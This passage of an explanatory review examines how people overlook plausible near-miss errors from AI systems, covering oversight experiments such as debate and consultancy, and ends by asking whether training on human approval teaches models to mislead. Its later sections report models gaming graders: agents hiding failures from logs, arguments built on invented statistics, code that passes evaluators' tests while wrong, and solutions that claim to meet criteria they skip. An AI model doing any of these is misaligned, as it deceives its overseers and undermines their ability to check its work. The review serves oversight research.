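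The researchers imitated this form in a mock social network and recruited people in Germany through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They kept 450 of 489 people, excluding those who had technical problems or reported harmless posts. Each participant saw 12 posts, two of them illegal. Both illegal posts were variants of one case, which was a display of a banned symbol, a call to commit a crime, incitement to hatred or an offer to sell prescription drugs. Participants could earn a bonus for choosing the right category and giving good reasons.

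One group of 150 had no help. A second group of 150 saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The remaining 150 saw arguments for and against a range of provisions, with none highlighted. For both groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other, and the researchers varied which came first. They also chose at random how the AI would be wrong:

- A near-miss suggestion was close in meaning to the right provision. For a post that incites hatred, it might be public incitement to crime.
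- An overbroad suggestion was related but reached too far, such as defamation of religions for the same post.
- An out-of-scope suggestion was legally irrelevant, such as the provision on violating someone's privacy with photographs.

Participants given a single AI suggestion chose the right provision 87% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Near-misses reduced accuracy the most. Sekwenz and colleagues plot the accuracy for each kind of error without printing the values, but readers can estimate them from the reported odds ratios and group sizes.

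The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the single-suggestion group, the odds of choosing the right provision were 2.71 times as high after an overbroad suggestion as after a near-miss, and 10.34 times as high after an out-of-scope one. The three kinds of error went to 54, 44 and 52 people, with the near-misses last. Of all 150 participants, 69 (46%) chose correctly. If $o$ is the odds of a correct choice after a near-miss, then

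$$52\cdot\frac{o}{1+o}+54\cdot\frac{2.71\,o}{1+2.71\,o}+44\cdot\frac{10.34\,o}{1+10.34\,o}=69$$

The solution is about 0.295, which corresponds to an accuracy of 23%. The same method gives the other estimates in this table. They are approximate because the published ratios also adjust for differences between the four cases.

| The AI's suggestion | One justified suggestion | Arguments for and against |
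|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87% | 82% |
| Near-miss | about 23% | about 76% |
| Overbroad | about 44% | about 78% |
| Out of scope | about 75% | about 69% |
| All wrong suggestions | 46% | 74% |

Participants scored about 12 percentage points lower with an irrelevant (out-of-scope) suggestion than with a correct one, and about 64 points lower with a near-miss. With only about 50 people in each group, the estimates are imprecise, but the gap between the extremes is far too large to attribute to chance. Rough 95% intervals are 14% to 36% for near-misses and 61% to 85% for out-of-scope errors. The evidence that overbroad errors fall in between is weaker. They differed from near-misses at $p=0.032$ in the main analysis, but in a comparison of each person's two posts, their difference from out-of-scope errors fell just short of the usual significance threshold ($p=0.054$).

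The 23% doesn't imply a 77% miss rate, because some participants may have rejected the AI's suggestion and then picked another wrong provision. Sekwenz and colleagues also don't report how often the unaided group chose correctly. If that group was right about half the time, near-misses made participants much less accurate than they would have been alone. The comparison between kinds of error doesn't depend on the unaided group's accuracy, though, because assignment to each kind was random.

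A more serious problem is that the researchers assigned the distances by judgement, and the distances are not symmetrical. Incitement to crime counts as a near-miss when the post incites hatred, but incitement to hatred counts as overbroad when the post incites crime. For the offer to sell drugs, the right choice was "something else", and the listed near-misses were incitement to crime and forging data. Neither is obviously close to drug dealing, and 61 of the 300 people with AI help had that case. Some of the near-misses may therefore have been fairly distant, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

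Each participant also saw only one wrong suggestion, so nobody could grow suspicious after a run of errors, but the study can't show whether people learn to catch near-misses with practice or whether the same people miss every kind. The four cases and three kinds of error give only twelve combinations, so an unusually persuasive rationale for one wrong provision could shift the result for its whole category. Erickson and Mattson's four questions had the same weakness, and other experimenters addressed it by writing new questions. The legal experiment also needs to be repeated with more cases.

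### Arguments for and against

When the AI was wrong, 74% of the group that saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision, compared with 46% of the group that saw a single suggestion. Nearly all the benefit came from near-miss and overbroad errors. Out-of-scope errors left little room for improvement, and estimated accuracy on them was slightly lower than with a single suggestion.

Sekwenz and colleagues describe the benefit as an approximately ten-fold increase in odds, with an odds ratio of 10.96. This ratio applies to near-misses, where the odds of being right rose from about 0.295 to 3.23. The probability rose from 23% to 76%, which is about 3.3 times as likely, not ten times as a reader might infer from the odds ratio. For all wrong suggestions together, the odds rose from 0.85 to 2.85, a raw odds ratio of about 3.3, and participants were 1.6 times as likely to be right. The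 ratio of 10.96 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.35 to 27.65.

It isn't clear why the display worked. On wrong trials, the AI still favoured the same wrong provision by giving it stronger supporting arguments, while many of the other provisions had weak or placeholder text. But unlike the single-suggestion group, this group saw arguments on both sides and had no highlighted answer. Participants may have weighed the arguments, or they may have made up their own minds without a recommendation to mislead them. The flat accuracy in the table, between roughly 69% and 82% whatever the AI favoured, is compatible with the second explanation. The unaided group's accuracy would help to decide between the two. If it was also about 75%, the display's main benefit may have been that it did less harm than a confident suggestion. The next section covers experiments that test two-sided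 arguments in general question answering.

When the AI was right, participants using the two-sided display took a median of 236 seconds instead of 204, and their accuracy was 82% instead of 87%, although the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. If these figures are accurate, a single suggestion gives better results overall only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time, or about 92% if all its errors are near-misses. A platform whose assistant is right 95% of the time would lose a little accuracy by switching to the two-sided display, even though the display greatly reduces the effect of each error.

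Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote for their reports, even when participants picked a better category. Two trained coders rated the reasons on coverage of the legal elements, proportionality, depth and overall quality, and found no reliable differences from the unaided group.

### Removal and misrouting

Sekwenz and colleagues also tried to measure what would happen after the report, so their study covers consequences as well as detection. They say their three kinds of error are "not intended to encode a universal severity ranking". Elsewhere they call categories further from the right one more "severe", as Bertinetto and colleagues did for image labels, but here too the word refers to distance.

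For overbroad errors, Sekwenz and colleagues looked at whether participants recommended a severe action, such as removing the post or suspending the account. With a single suggestion, 44 of 54 people (81.5%) did so, compared with 44 of 48 (91.7%) with arguments on both sides. The difference was not statistically reliable, but there is no sign that better classification led to milder enforcement. They call this outcome over-removal, which is a questionable name because all of these posts were illegal and removing them may have been right.

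For out-of-scope errors, Sekwenz and colleagues planned to measure misrouting, which they defined as failing to send the case to an out-of-scope option. By that definition, all 50 people given two-sided arguments misrouted the post, as did 42 of the 44 given a single suggestion. Yet the estimates above suggest that about 70% of these people had chosen the right legal provision. The researchers attribute the result to a limitation of the measurement or the interface and draw no conclusion about misrouting.

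So the study gives strong evidence about which wrong suggestions people follow and almost none about which do more harm. The errors people followed most often could easily be the less harmful ones. A hateful post that a user reports as incitement to crime may still reach a moderator who deals with dangerous speech, whereas one reported as a privacy violation could end up with the wrong team. But if the platform checks the post only against the provision the user names, even a near-miss could lead it to reject a valid report.

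### Planted scores for teaching videos

The third design measures closeness as a numerical gap. *EduPanel*, the source of the detection rates used earlier to calculate surviving errors, tested 12 raters from universities in Taiwan, all with at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. They watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's scores and rationales, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

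The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that were at least two points away from the originals. Raters knew that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that anyone had altered them. After screening, 26 valid planted errors remained. An error counted as caught if a rater gave it an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5.

| Size of planted error | Share caught |
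|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Raters also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores, so they objected to scores that were off by two points only about three times as often as to correct ones. They caught undeserved praise somewhat more often than undeserved criticism (51% vs. 40%).

The trend agrees with the other experiments, but it is weaker evidence. The 312 judgements covered only 26 different errors, or about nine for each size of gap if they were evenly spread. A score that is two points off is also not always a clear mistake. Before seeing the AI's scores, raters differed from the reference score by an average of 0.87 points and agreed only moderately with one another. The reference score itself came from a single researcher who had read the AI's comments. Some raters who accepted a two-point error may have thought the score was reasonable. When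 the right answer is a matter of judgement, errors close to it are harder to catch partly because they are less clearly errors.

Unlike most chatbot users, the raters had already scored every video themselves, so a planted score of 1 was hard to overlook when they had given a 5. Having their own scores also limited the consequences of missing an error, and these raters rarely made a wrong decision after accepting a wrong score. They revised their own score in 21% of cases with a planted error, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted score, or about 11 of the 312 judgements.

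The study contained one error that had not been planted. A video on meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly places DNA copying in prophase I. The cell copies its DNA before division begins, in the S phase of interphase. The AI judge flagged the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, when they had no AI scores. One rater commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

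This is a clear example of a near-miss error because the process is real and belongs to the same topic, and only the stage is wrong. A single case can't show how often raters miss such errors, and these raters' teaching experience was not necessarily in biology. Still, none of the 12 objected, so the video would have passed both a majority vote and a rule that rejected it on a single objection.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

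Researchers plant errors so that they know what a checker should find, but they also decide which errors to plant. For the teaching videos, they excluded any error that required knowledge from outside the video, which would have ruled out the DNA mistake. The scores on these planted errors therefore measure how well raters notice problems they are able to check, and are probably higher than they would be for errors that raters lack the knowledge to catch. In the Moses experiments, researchers write the questions to deceive, so a miss rate of around 50% is weak evidence of how often readers overlook such slips in ordinary text.

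Planted errors are also common in these experiments. Half of the 40 questions in Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment were distorted, the legal assistant was wrong about one of two illegal posts, and the researchers had altered more than a quarter of the AI's scores for the teaching videos. Bottoms and colleagues found that people catch errors more reliably when errors are frequent, so someone using a model that is wrong once in fifty answers may catch them less reliably than these participants did. None of the experiments that tested several distances also varied how often errors occurred, so it is unclear whether rarity makes near-misses harder to catch to a greater degree than distant errors.

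## Oversight experiments with judges who lack the expertise

Scalable oversight researchers seldom vary how far an error is from the truth. They usually show people wrong answers that a model gives or argues for, which these people lack the expertise to reject outright, and count how often they reach the right answer. This resembles real supervision more closely than a trivia question does, and several experiments also test whether help from an AI improves people's accuracy.

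### Sandwiching

To test an oversight method, researchers need to know the right answers, but the overseer must not know them. In 2021, Cotra proposed a design for this known as sandwiching. Non-experts supervise a model that is capable enough to do the task but may not do it as intended. Experts take no part until the end, when they judge the outcome. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a method as better when it leaves a smaller gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision.

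For example, people who have read only the abstract of a scientific paper could supervise a model that has read all of it. People who have read the whole paper could then mark the answers. Many researchers save the experts' time by using questions with an existing answer key.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment with two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists of exam questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts, which participants had limited time to read. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. The researchers considered this an encouraging sign for scalable oversight.

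Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants who ended up with the right answer to the exam questions had sent the model fewer messages than those who ended up with a wrong one (4.5 vs. 5.6 on average, and 3.6 vs. 5.8 in a replication). If questioning the model had exposed its errors, longer conversations should have led to the right answer more often. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may often have answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer because they believed it knew more.

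An invented example shows how well this strategy can work. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25). The model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers what they know and defers to the model on the rest, they score 79% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65). That is higher than the model's 65% and their own unaided 55%, yet they miss all of the model's errors on the questions where they defer.

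The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same correlation even if questioning the model helped. The reading questions also showed no such pattern, even though participants beat the model there too. But if the explanation is right, the advantage will shrink as models learn the facts that people used to contribute, and disappear once a model knows everything the person knows.

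### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few laypeople could answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. In the first, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions. They estimated how likely each option was to be correct, chatted with a model, and then gave new estimates. They spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up elsewhere.

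The researchers collected the model's answers beforehand and chose the questions so that it was right on exactly three of the four each participant saw. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. The chat model is more than three years old. It was the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 according to the methods section, but the June 2023 version of GPT-4 according to other passages.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers.

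Each participant faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, so there were 192 such cases. In 72 of them (38%), the participant finally favoured the right answer. Given the overall accuracy, participants must have been right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right.

Even 38% overstates how well they caught errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations behind this figure and found 20 in which the model had supported the right answer this time. In another 12, the participant had not worked out the answer by questioning the model. Four of these participants, for instance, had apparently given the opposite of the answer they intended. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192 cases, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. Looking for contradictions may also work less well on newer models, whose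 wrong answers could be more consistent.

Half of the participants saw the model's arguments for both options before the chat. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than the other half's (73% vs. 69%). In an unplanned analysis, though, they were more accurate when the model was wrong, much like the people who saw the two-sided legal display. There was no sign of a matching drop in accuracy when the model was right.

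The second experiment gave people more time and access to the internet. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read an answer and explanation from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and adjusted their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. One group also received a list of AI-written questions to guide this research. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

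The group with this guidance scored 73% and the group without it 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. Ten other people answered the questions without AI help and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. These ten people were a small group and were not assigned at random. Still, the other participants' scores clustered near 75%, as they would if most of them had agreed with GPT-4.

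After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the rise in confidence in wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. They suggest that participants may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. This would be a particular problem with near-misses. If an explanation contains nine true statements and one false one, a reader who checks three at random has a 70% chance of finding only true ones.

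### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, the opposing debater has a strong incentive to point out the flaw in a wrong answer, so the judge does not have to find it alone. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The consultant, who may be a person or a model, has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%.

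*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested both methods with questions about texts that the experts could read but the judges could not. When people played the experts, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, which implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer. When AI models played the experts, judges did no better after debates (78%) than after consultancies (80%), partly because the models of 2023 were bad at arguing for wrong answers.

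Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) did find an advantage with AI debaters. Human judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, where consultants who argued for the wrong answer often misled them. Letting judges interact with the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

The judges in both studies had enough expertise to answer the questions but did not have the text. If a debater quotes the passage that settles a question about a story, the judge can read it and decide. A layperson who reads the relevant section of a statute, however, may still not know whether it applies.

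*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent test, which involved no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, argued both sides of 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each question had a true and a false answer, and the false one fitted a broader misconception. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed is likely to accept that US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half the judges started with the correct general belief and half with the misconception. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also studied judges with strong prior beliefs, in that case about COVID-19.

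Each judge read one debate, with three short turns per side. Judges chose the true answer 41% of the time before the debate and 58% after it, a statistically significant improvement. Consultancy had little effect (51% before and 49% after).

The result is weaker than it looks. Of the 92 judges in the debate group, 38 were correct before the debate and 53 after it. The later figure is not reliably better than a coin toss (a rough 95% interval runs from 47% to 67%) or than the 49% after consultancy. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so its accuracy would probably have risen somewhat even if the judges had learned nothing and guessed again.

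Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% for a single judge to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not help. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were made with that much confidence. The debates helped weaker AI judges much less consistently.

Consultancy is an easy method to beat, however, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Outside experiments, a model normally argues for the answer it rates as most likely, which may be right 75% or 95% of the time. Recchia and colleagues used this setup, called open consultancy, in their experiments. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

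### Evidence with and without a verdict

A simpler form of help is to show people the material an AI found and leave out its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked lay raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, written out its reasoning and given a verdict. Each group of raters saw this work in one of nine forms or saw none of it. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where its verdict was right about 60% of the time.

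| What raters saw | Rater accuracy when the AI was right | Rater accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly below 62% |
| Two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

Raters who saw everything gained the most accuracy when the AI was right but lost accuracy when it was wrong. Search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The two opposing write-ups, which resemble a one-round debate, may have had no effect because raters ignored them.

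Jain and colleagues then combined people and AI. They used the AI's verdict on sentences where it was confident and a majority vote of raters with quotations on the other 280. This was 91.3% accurate on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. It is one of the better results for lay oversight, but the AI's confidence determined which sentences people saw. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, only about 111 of them among the 280 sentences, so more than half never reached a human rater.

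The quotations also stopped helping with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83% on the full set. On the 280 difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score reduced accuracy.

Suggestions also helped raters more when the model's own answer was right in a study of harder questions, which ranged from advanced science to spotting suspicious behaviour by AI assistants. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, selected the questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed lay raters its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The raters' accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own. It rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model had answered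 correctly and by 5 points on the others, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Raters tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

A checker who cannot judge an answer can still decline to accept it and pass it to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

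Some participants could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model that nearly always got these questions wrong. From the second experiment (1b) onwards, the researchers used recordings of its wrong answers. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically. In the versions with money at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

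| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. Putting money at stake made people consult the AI a little less often and get more answers right, but they still declined far less often than people without it.

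Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions and the model so that the advice would be wrong. People have good reason to follow a chatbot that is usually right, and the experiments don't show how often they would decline to answer when using one. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got these questions right, except for the hardest one. The large rise in confidence is still worrying for oversight, because a person who feels sure of an answer has no reason to ask an expert.

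### How close the wrong answers were

None of these studies breaks down its results by how close the wrong answer was to the right one. They measure how often people defer to wrong answers in general, so they don't show whether people overlook near-miss errors more often than distant ones.

Many of the wrong answers were probably near-misses, though. When a question asks about the colour of a uniform, the wrong answer is normally another colour. One of Recchia and colleagues' questions asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in one word, which meant crying in one and screaming in the other. Researchers have good reason to choose plausible alternatives, because an absurd one would make the question too easy, but this leaves few distant errors to compare with the near-misses.

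Most participants in the legal experiment chose the right provision even when the AI had suggested an irrelevant one. They did not defer completely, so the closeness of a wrong answer to the right one may affect whether people accept it. If people defer mainly to answers that seem to be of the right kind, the results of the oversight experiments are a better guide to near-misses than to errors in general, and they probably overstate how often people would accept an absurd answer.

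When Xu and colleagues looked at individual cases, however, they found that the model's suggestions helped most when they reduced the work of checking, for example when a near-miss answer was easy to correct. The task may explain why near-misses helped. Raters had to give their own answer and could search the internet, so a nearly correct suggestion gave them a useful starting point. A user who only has to decide whether to accept an answer may stop checking as soon as it looks right.

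## Whether training on human approval yields errors people miss

The oversight experiments used models that had already finished training, so a missed error affected only that answer. When a model is trained on annotators' judgements, as in RLHF, each wrong answer they accept is also rewarded. If annotators accept some kinds of wrong answer more readily than others, training should make those kinds more common.

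### The reward for seeming correct

The hypothesis depends on a gap between the reward for being correct, which developers want but usually find too expensive to measure on every answer, and the reward for seeming correct to an evaluator with limited time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, add a third, the reward the model receives in training, which comes from a cheaper substitute for the evaluator, such as a reward model. They expect the substitute to share the evaluator's weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit the substitute may mislead people too.

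Suppose a model is right with probability $c$, and evaluators accept a share $a$ of its correct answers and a share $m$ of its wrong ones, so that $m$ is the miss rate. Then

$$\text{approval}=c\,a+(1-c)\,m$$

If evaluators made no mistakes, a model's approval rate would equal its accuracy. Because they do make mistakes, the model can raise its approval rate either by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If the model is right half the time and evaluators accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, raising accuracy by ten percentage points adds four points of approval. Raising the share of wrong answers they accept by ten points adds five. Greater accuracy adds less approval when evaluators are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

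### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a version of this hypothesis for evaluators who see only part of what a model does. In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. If an installation fails, the agent can keep the error message out of the log. An evaluator who finds no message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried the installation.

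In an example with invented values, a visible failure is worth −2 to the user, a hidden failure −3 because the user won't know to fix it, and no attempt 0. An evaluator who thinks an empty log conceals a failure with probability $p$ values that log at $-3p$. Hiding a failure therefore earns a better score than showing it whenever $p$ is below two-thirds, although it is always worse for the user.

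The general result compares the behaviour that training would select with the behaviour that is truly best. Let $J$ be the true average value of a model's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value in the evaluator's eyes. The difference between them is

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar{E}^{+}-\bar{E}^{-}$$

where $\bar{E}^{+}$ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the behaviour and $\bar{E}^{-}$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. If training selects behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, the left side of the equation must be larger for the selected behaviour. So the evaluator must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. The second, overjustification, means that the model sacrifices real value to make its work look as good as it is, for instance by filling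 the log with details that the user would rather not see.

The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that training finds the best-scoring behaviour from unlimited feedback. It also concerns evaluators who lack information rather than expertise. The argument probably applies to lay verifiers too, because they can read the whole answer but may not know the fact that decides whether it is right. More suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem, because an evaluator who distrusts every short log gives the agent a reason to write long ones.

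### Evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested the hypothesis on people, using two sets of tasks with known answers. For each question in QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, they kept only the right answer and the wrong answer that had attracted the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it. For APPS, a set of programming problems, the model had to write a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the official tests (34 per problem on average).

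Both models were small, with seven billion parameters. For QuALITY, the researchers trained Llama 2 with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and choose the better one. For APPS, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model, Deepseek-Coder, for passing the two easiest official tests.

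The evaluators had relevant backgrounds. The 35 people who judged QuALITY answers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and the 10 who judged programs were students with experience in Python. They had 3 minutes for each QuALITY answer and 10 minutes for each program. The QuALITY evaluators could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take most people about 15 minutes. They earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after this training.

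| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. The miss rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, making it about 1.6 times as high. The paper's abstract reports this increase as "24.1%", but it is 24.1 percentage points.

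After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong about its answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two options. Missed errors explain only part of this. If the model's accuracy stayed at about half, the changes in approval and error rate imply that the share of correct answers evaluators accepted also fell by about ten percentage points.

Carelessness among the evaluators is unlikely to explain the result. The QuALITY evaluators used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded the models for correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

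### How the answers misled people

The untrained QuALITY model often made errors that were easy to notice. It might begin by defending option A and end by defending B, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with its answer. The trained model argued consistently for one option and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. It also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so evaluators who looked for them found them. Other arguments contained subtle causal errors.

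The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all the three to five tests an evaluator typically ran. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their tests. They contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

### Faults in the experiment

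Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) planned to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, both QuALITY reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

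The model also saw little of the story during training, because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 86–88% as insufficient. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. A model that can't find the right answer can increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively for the answer it gives.

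In a follow-up experiment, the model and the general reward model received the full stories, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% at the end of the original experiment.

It is less clear which change made the difference. When they kept the new model and the reasoning step but removed the full stories again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so access to the stories clearly mattered for learning the task. But they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling as the reward rose, so the faults alone can't explain the original decline. Their definition is also stricter than the original hypothesis, which requires only that approval rise faster than accuracy.

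Chandna and colleagues reran only this one setting. They didn't repeat the human study, so they have no miss rates for the corrected model. A model that is right 72% of the time could still make errors that are harder to catch. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, although they expect the same faults to affect it. For programming, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't retrain that model either.

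Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, to imitate people with no time to check a long text. They said that common training software also shortens inputs, and that developers with less computing power may face the same problem. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions none of these choices, and consider them bugs.

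The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. A grader that can't check the source is a realistic weak supervisor, and close to the case that Lang and colleagues analyse. But scalable oversight is meant for models that know more than their supervisors, and the model in training usually couldn't have known the answer. The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in ordinary training, where being right is often the easiest way to get approval. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

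### Models that learn to please a grader

More recent experiments find similar effects without those faults, though their graders are models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, saw each problem and solution in full and judged whether the final answer was correct. On problems held back from training, the trained model's accuracy rose to about 73% and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a weaker judge, the decline began sooner. Adding a critic that argued against each solution, as in debate, raised the peak to about 75% and largely prevented the decline.

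Most of the tricks were crude. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the model's solutions contained comments that imitated the judge. The model also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Most people would presumably notice a solution that includes its own favourable verdict. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a similar case in which a model, judged against a list of criteria, increasingly claimed to have met them. It did so even when it had left out the required explanation, and the judge could still give it a high score.

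Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied whether such training teaches a model to pursue its grader's approval rather than what its developers intend. These goals are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To separate them, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other on documents in which those preferences were swapped.

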